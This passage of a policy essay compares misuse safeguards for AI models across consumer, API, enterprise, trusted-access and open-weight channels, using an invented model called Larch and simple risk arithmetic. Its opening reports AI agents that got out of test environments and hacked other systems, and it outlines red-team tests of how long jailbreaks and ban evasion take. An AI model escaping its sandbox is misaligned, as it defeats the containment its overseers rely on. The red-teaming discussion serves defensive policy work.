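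Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Like METR's reviews, these investigations would mainly concern how the models behave. The Commission could also examine customer vetting if a developer relies on it to reduce a systemic risk, but it has not yet shown how closely it would do so.

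California's attorney general enforces SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. A large developer can break the law by failing to follow its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, once in force, will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law sets up regular site visits like the DEA's.

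California's maximum fine is less than the total Taminco paid, and it would be small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Bad publicity might matter more. A larger weakness is that fining companies for breaking their own frameworks can reward them for writing vague ones. A company that promises to vet customers "as appropriate" is much harder to catch in a violation than one that promises to check every applicant's employer.

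### Figures to ask a provider for

Without routine inspections, customers and regulators can at least ask providers for better figures, though the most useful figures depend on the channel. Trusted access has its own row in the table because vetted users may reach a model through an app, an API or an enterprise contract.

| Channel or programme | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Consumer interface | Time from first misuse to action, and the false-flag rate |
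| Developer API | Share of traffic attributable to an identified user, and time to action against both users and customers |
| Enterprise contract | False-flag rate, and time from an alert to a decision by the customer or provider |
| Trusted access | Applications refused, approvals revoked, and results of test applications |
| Open weights | Results of fine-tuning attacks before release, and the API figures from companies that host the model |

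All of these figures can mislead, sometimes without any dishonesty by the provider.

The share of API traffic attributable to an identified user depends on what "identified" means. A customer that sends the same safety identifier for all its users would appear to have identified every user. Providers should therefore count traffic with any identifier separately from traffic that they or their customers can trace to a verified person or organisation. Even if 95 per cent of requests have genuine identifiers, most of the misuse could be in the other 5 per cent.

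Time to action covers only the misuse that a provider finds, so better monitoring can make the average look worse. Suppose a provider stops nine cases after two days each, then improves its monitoring and discovers three others that had lasted 90 days each. Its average rises from two days to 24. The median stays at two days and doesn't reflect the long cases. Publishing the full range would avoid both problems.

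A false-flag rate can mean the share of innocent users that a detector flags, or the share of flags that are wrong. In the invented example of an open service described earlier, the detector flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent users, but more than 98 per cent of its flags were wrong. A company could report whichever number looked better, so it should report both. It should also have someone recheck a sample of the flags that reviewers dismissed, because dismissing real misuse makes the detector look less accurate than it is.

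Refusals are harder to interpret. A programme that refuses 40 per cent of applicants might be strict or have a confusing form, while one that refuses 2 per cent might be careless or have requirements that discourage dishonest people from applying. The reasons for refusal would be more informative than the total. Separate figures for individuals, small firms and large companies would also help show whether the programme favours big customers.

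The number of revoked approvals is similarly hard to interpret. If a provider revokes none in a year, every customer may have behaved well, or nobody may have checked. The provider should also report how many approved customers it reviewed and what prompted each revocation. Five revocations prompted by the provider's own reviews are much better evidence of monitoring than five prompted by newspaper stories.

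Test applications come closest to measuring directly how well vetting works. An outside tester would arrange with the provider's senior managers to submit applications that ought to fail, without the vetting staff knowing. Some should use a real identity but give an implausible reason for needing the model, since false documents test only one part of the process. The tester could also check whether the provider notices when a different person starts using an approved account.

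A small test can make a provider's vetting look better than it is. A provider that wrongly approves 14 per cent of false applications still has about a one in 20 chance of refusing all 20 in a test. With 100 applications, a provider that wrongly approves about 3 per cent has the same chance of refusing them all. The result also depends on how convincing the applications are, so a provider that writes its own could make them too easy.

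A provider could pass all these tests by refusing nearly everybody. Testers should therefore include honest applicants with unusual circumstances, such as a security researcher who works alone, and report how many the provider turns away.

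## Choosing safeguards for one model across its channels

Even a provider with good measurements has to decide how strict the safeguards on each channel should be. Precursor chemical law can help with that decision, but only where AI misuse resembles drug making.

### Where the chemical comparison breaks down

An illegal drug maker needs more of the precursor for every batch, so a limit on purchases restricts production for as long as the laboratory operates. But anyone who gets an answer from an AI model can save it, reuse it and share it widely, so a daily cap on questions gives almost no protection when one explanation is enough to cause harm.

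How often one explanation gives an attacker enough help depends on the field. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of its defences, because it expects attackers to need repeated help with problems at several steps. OpenAI presents this as a hypothesis, and the assumption seems safer for novices than for experts, who might lack only one piece of knowledge. In cybersecurity, OpenAI assesses whole operations and campaigns, in which attackers also come back many times. Assessing a user's requests together over weeks is therefore useful in both fields, but it can't replace refusing to give the most dangerous answers.

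Quantity limits work best against distillation, because a company training a rival model gains very little from one answer but a lot from millions. The limit has to cover linked accounts, though. Shah and colleagues describe how bank customers split up transactions to avoid the reports that banks must file above $10,000 a day, until the law made splitting an offence. An AI provider can forbid customers from splitting their use across accounts and treat linked accounts as one customer, though it can't make splitting an offence.

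A user who finds a reusable jailbreak can publish it as easily as an answer from the model, whereas a trafficker who gets a drum of precursor past a careless seller has only that drum. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) simulated the sudden failure of an AI assistant's safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, because misuse projects take time. Their imagined developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. A month would be too slow for harm that someone could complete in a few days.

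AI providers can read what a customer is asking for, so they resemble companies that make DNA to order more than they resemble chemical sellers. According to Shah and colleagues, most leading DNA companies check each order against lists of dangerous pathogens, and staff review near matches.

Reporting duties are hard to carry over from chemicals to AI because AI has no equivalent of the DEA to receive reports about suspicious customers. Providers therefore have to design most of their reporting themselves. Identity checks, record-keeping and resale limits are easier to carry over.

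### An invented model in four channels

Suppose a company has built a model called Larch. It can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks with little human help. It can also help a novice work with a known disease agent, though the novice would need weeks of troubleshooting. The best open-weight model is about six months behind it. All figures in this example are illustrative.

| Choice | Consumer app | Developer API | Enterprise contract | Open weights |
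|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Email and phone number, with official identification only for advanced work | Verified customer, and an identifier for each end user | Verified company, whose staff log in through it | No check would survive the first shared copy |
| Default refusals | Refuse to build attacks or give practical help with dangerous agents | The same, but stricter for requests without an identifier | The same, with fewer refusals for approved teams | Assume that users will remove them |
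| Monitoring window | Text for 30 days, risk scores for 180 | The same, for each end user and for the whole customer | The same, with the text in the customer's storage | None |
| Onward supply | No sharing or resale | Finished products only, unless the provider approves a reseller | Staff and named contractors only | Licence terms for companies that host the model |
| Reporting | To the police, for credible and serious threats, after human review | The same, and customers report suspected misuse to the provider within 24 hours | Alerts to two departments, and a severity signal to the provider | A public address for reports of misuse |
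| Withdrawal | Stricter refusals, then a ban with a right of appeal | The end user first, then the customer after seven days' notice | The team first, then the company | Impossible |

The app has the most users, and the provider knows little about each of them. Demanding a passport from a tenant who wants help with a letter would exclude people without documents and create a large store of personal data for very little benefit. Larch's provider therefore asks for identification only when a request needs the restricted abilities. Shah and colleagues describe a design of this kind, in which a permission check begins once the system detects an attempt to use a dangerous ability. The check is separate from the model's refusal training, so a simple jailbreak can't get past it.

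Keeping risk scores for 180 days helps the provider notice a slow project even after it has deleted the early conversations. But a virology student might carry a high score for six months because of one essay. Since most flags on an open service are false, a high score should lead to human review and never to an automatic ban. The ban on sharing accounts will annoy families who use one account. The possibility of a police report will discourage some people from asking about violent thoughts, so the provider reports only serious threats.

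The API needs the most work, because the provider doesn't know who is typing. Stricter refusals for requests without a user identifier give customers a reason to supply one. A library whose website answers visitors' questions without a login would get more refusals, and a small developer might have to build an account system. Blocking all requests without an identifier would be too harsh, since hardly any library visitors need a dangerous answer. Requiring approval for resellers will also reduce competition and may raise prices.

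Seven days' notice protects an honest business from losing its product overnight. It would also give a dishonest one a week to finish its work, so the provider should be able to cut off Larch's most dangerous abilities at once. The provider doesn't offer fine-tuning for Larch, because customers could use it to weaken the refusals. Without fine-tuning, some businesses will get worse results in their own style or specialist language.

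In the enterprise channel, an approved security team gets fewer refusals only if its company accepts monitoring and lets an auditor examine a sample of flagged cases. Registered chemical companies accept the same bargain. A small firm without staff to review alerts should be able to let the provider hold the records. Having to name every contractor will slow down a company that needs outside help during an emergency, so an administrator should be able to add one immediately and complete the paperwork later.

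The provider doesn't publish Larch's weights for now. If it did, licence terms would be a poor substitute for the controls it would lose. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which their licence prohibited. But while the weights are withheld, a clinic that wants to keep patient records in its building must use a weaker model, and researchers can't study Larch on their own machines. The provider could still let researchers run experiments in a controlled environment without copying the weights.

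Every six months, the provider repeats its fine-tuning attacks on Larch, compares it with the best open models and reviews the decision.

### When tightening one channel backfires

Suppose 100 people try to misuse Larch in a year, half in the app and half through the API. In the app 2 per cent succeed, compared with 10 per cent on the API, perhaps because a blocked API user can easily return under a new identifier. The provider then improves the app's safeguards and cuts the success rate there to 0.5 per cent.

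| Situation | Successes in the app | Successes on the API | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50 × 2% = 1 | 50 × 10% = 5 | 6 |
| After it, if nobody moves | 50 × 0.5% = 0.25 | 50 × 10% = 5 | 5.25 |
| After it, if half the app's misusers move | 25 × 0.5% = 0.125 | 75 × 10% = 7.5 | About 7.6 |

The provider has made the app four times safer, but the expected number of successful misuses across all channels has risen by about a quarter. If the provider counted only misuse in the app, it would see a fall from 1 to about 0.1 and might consider the change very successful.

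Each misuser who stays in the app lowers the expected total by 1.5 percentage points, from 2 to 0.5 per cent. Each one who moves raises it by 8 points, from 2 to 10 per cent. The share who must move before the change backfires is:

(old app rate − new app rate) ÷ (API rate − new app rate) = (2 − 0.5) ÷ (10 − 0.5) ≈ 16 per cent

That is about eight of the app's 50 misusers. The formula doesn't depend on the number of misusers, so the provider doesn't need to know it. If the API's success rate were 3 per cent, 60 per cent of the app's misusers would have to move. If it were 2 per cent or lower, the change couldn't backfire, because nobody could improve their chances by moving.

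It is therefore better to start with the weaker channel. If the provider made the API four times safer instead, its success rate for misusers would fall to 2.5 per cent and the expected total to 2.25. Any misusers who moved to the app would have a slightly lower chance of succeeding than those who stayed with the API.

Some misusers might leave for an open-weight model. Suppose half of those on the improved API switch to one that gives them a 6 per cent chance. The total rises from 2.25 to about 3.1, which is still much better than 6. The provider could easily miss this rise, however, because it would see only about 1.6 in its own records.

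#### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that everyone who leaves the app opens an API account, but some would give up. If 25 people left and 17 stopped trying, eight would reach the API, and the total would be about 5.9, slightly better than before. But the people who persist may be the most capable, in which case their success rate on the API could be higher than 10 per cent.

It also ignores delay. Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards mainly as a cost in time. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so a project with an unguarded model takes 20 days. If getting each answer past the safeguards takes another half a day, the project takes 70 days. The novice has the same chance of success after 70 days as they would otherwise have had after 20, but many people will have lost interest by then. Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected harm as:

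*aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. To find the harm that the assistant adds, the developer subtracts the harm it would expect if the assistant didn't exist. This calculation assumes a fixed number of attempts, so it leaves out people who arrive from another channel, and a provider needs a second calculation to count them.

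Successful attempts at misuse can also differ in how much harm they do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines risk as how often a harmful chain of events begins, multiplied by its chance of succeeding and by the damage it does. People who misuse Larch might do more damage through the API, where software can repeat an attack automatically. Average harm can be misleading because a few disasters may account for much of it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that damage will exceed some level.

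Finally, the sum leaves out lawful users. A change that prevents one success but blocks thousands of security workers may not be worthwhile.

### Judging the three positions

People who want equal safeguards on every channel are right that leaving one weak is dangerous. Illicit drug makers have repeatedly moved to less regulated products and countries, and people who misuse AI can switch channels even more easily. A single set of rules, such as Anthropic's Covered Model policies, is also easy to explain and check.

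But the same measures can protect some channels better than others, since an account ban that stops one person in the app could cut off a whole business on the API. Applying the same measures to open weights is also impossible. And even if every channel for one model has the same safeguards, other models may have weaker ones. Anthropic says customers who want zero data retention (ZDR) can keep it with earlier Claude models, which is sensible if those models are less dangerous but still gives misusers an alternative.

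Setting safeguards by channel deals with these practical differences. Abbate and Lekas of SIIA, a software trade association, argued that misuse risk depends on a model's openness, its use and who has access to its weights or API. They warned that treating all models alike could produce recommendations that don't suit every system. They are right, but a provider still has to decide how much protection is enough. Larch's provider could call a 2 per cent success rate appropriate for the app and 10 per cent appropriate for the API, especially if stricter API checks would reduce its sales.

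Setting safeguards by verified user has the clearest benefit for lawful users. Astra completed far more defensive security work with Daybreak Blue than without it, and improving the public app's refusals could not have safely achieved the same result. Verification also identifies a person the provider can question when a customer's requests change.

If trusted access is the main safeguard, however, too much depends on the vetting. Suppose each of Larch's 100 misusers has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding, so the provider expects two successes. If three of them get into a trusted access programme where 60 per cent succeed, the expected total rises to about 3.7. A programme with few refusals can be the weakest channel, and a stolen login may be enough to enter it.

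Ordinary users would be worse off too. Toh and Jain assign a system to the highest tier that any of their criteria indicates, so Larch's cyber ability alone would put it in the top tier, available only to vetted organisations and purposes. The tenant with the letter would have to use a different model, even though Larch can help with letters without putting anyone at risk. Toh and Jain accept that restricting the best models concentrates ability among fewer people. Allowing everyone the safer uses and verifying people who want the dangerous ones would reduce that problem.

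### The same maximum risk, reached by different means

These positions can be combined. A provider could set one maximum acceptable risk for all channels, then choose measures for each channel, such as verification, based on what it needs to stay below that limit.

Toh and Jain express a similar idea mathematically. In their scheme, the permitted breadth of access is the largest value of *X* that satisfies:

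*R*(*C*, *A*, *D*, *K*) ≤ *R*ₘₐₓ

*R* is the expected risk, which depends on the system's capability *C*, its autonomy *A*, how serious the consequences are in its field *D*, and the strength of control *K*, which weakens as access widens. *R*ₘₐₓ is the most risk a regulator will tolerate. Toh and Jain compare the two to decide how widely to offer a whole system. A provider could apply the same test to each channel, and Larch's weights would fail it by a wide margin.

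The provider also has to decide what the maximum applies to. A limit on each channel's total harm would be easy to game, since splitting one channel into two would double the allowance. A common success rate avoids this problem and gives misusers no reason to switch channels, but it allows the total number of successes to grow as more misusers arrive. If 2 per cent succeed on every channel and the number of misusers on the API doubles from 50 to 100, while the other channels have 50 between them, the expected number of successes rises from two to three.

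The rule therefore needs a common maximum rate and a limit for the whole model. To bring the total back to two in this example, the provider would have to cut the rate in both channels to about 1.3 per cent. It should also set a lower rate wherever a typical success does more damage.

Other industries already regulate some risks by their results. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries with two such limits require companies whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate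 to the benefit.

A middle band would suit AI well, because the provider would have to weigh the burden on lawful users before adding another check. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers of models with systemic risk already set acceptable risk levels before release, according to *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Providers could apply those levels to each channel.

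#### Can anyone measure risk in each channel?

The best argument against the combined rule is that nobody can observe the numbers it depends on. Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates too unreliable to determine decisions. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the information is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about who might want to cause harm.

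In the Larch case, a provider could learn little from experience. If 50 people try to misuse the app and each has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year, there is a 36 per cent chance that nobody succeeds that year. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance, the chance that nobody succeeds is 78 per cent. A year without a success therefore couldn't establish which rate is correct, even if the provider knew that there were 50 misusers and could recognise every success.

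Experts can fill some gaps, but suitable ones are scarce. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* used human experts for only one of its risk models when estimating how much AI helps attackers, and used language models to simulate experts for the rest. A company that wants to launch a product also has a reason to prefer low estimates, and giving precise figures could make guesses look scientific.

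A provider can compare its channels without knowing the exact risk in any of them. It could give the same testers the same set of harmful requests in each channel and record how long they take to get useful answers. If they need 40 hours in the app and six on the API, the API is probably weaker, and the provider should strengthen it first. As the displacement sum showed, correcting a difference this large matters more than making small improvements to the stronger channel.

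Clymer and colleagues offer a practical way to do this. The developer doesn't ban testers' accounts during the main test, because constant bans would interrupt the search for weaknesses. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the main result. Where channels share a model and classifiers, a provider could run the main test once, then repeat the test of identity checks for the app, the API and enterprise contracts. Testers can't legally try everything a criminal would, such as stealing logins, so experts would still have to estimate part of the result.

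Koessler and colleagues also suggest using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on those thresholds. Larch's provider might decide that a model with Larch's cyber ability needs safeguards that hold out for at least 40 hours in every channel. That figure would be a rough judgement, but outsiders could check whether each channel met it. Asking separate assessors to estimate each step of an attack would make it harder for the provider to steer the final figure.

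This reply works well for comparing hosted channels but less well for deciding how much overall risk is acceptable. Two channels could hold out for equally long and both be too dangerous. Using very cautious estimates would only partly solve this, because it could block a great deal of lawful work. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, though they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

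They also find it difficult to justify safeguards in this way when a few requests could cause serious harm. Even if the average is 40 hours, a single attempt could succeed in the first hour, and that could be enough to cause the harm. The provider should refuse such requests from ordinary users in every hosted channel, allow exceptions only for vetted specialists whose work requires the answers, and keep the weights private.
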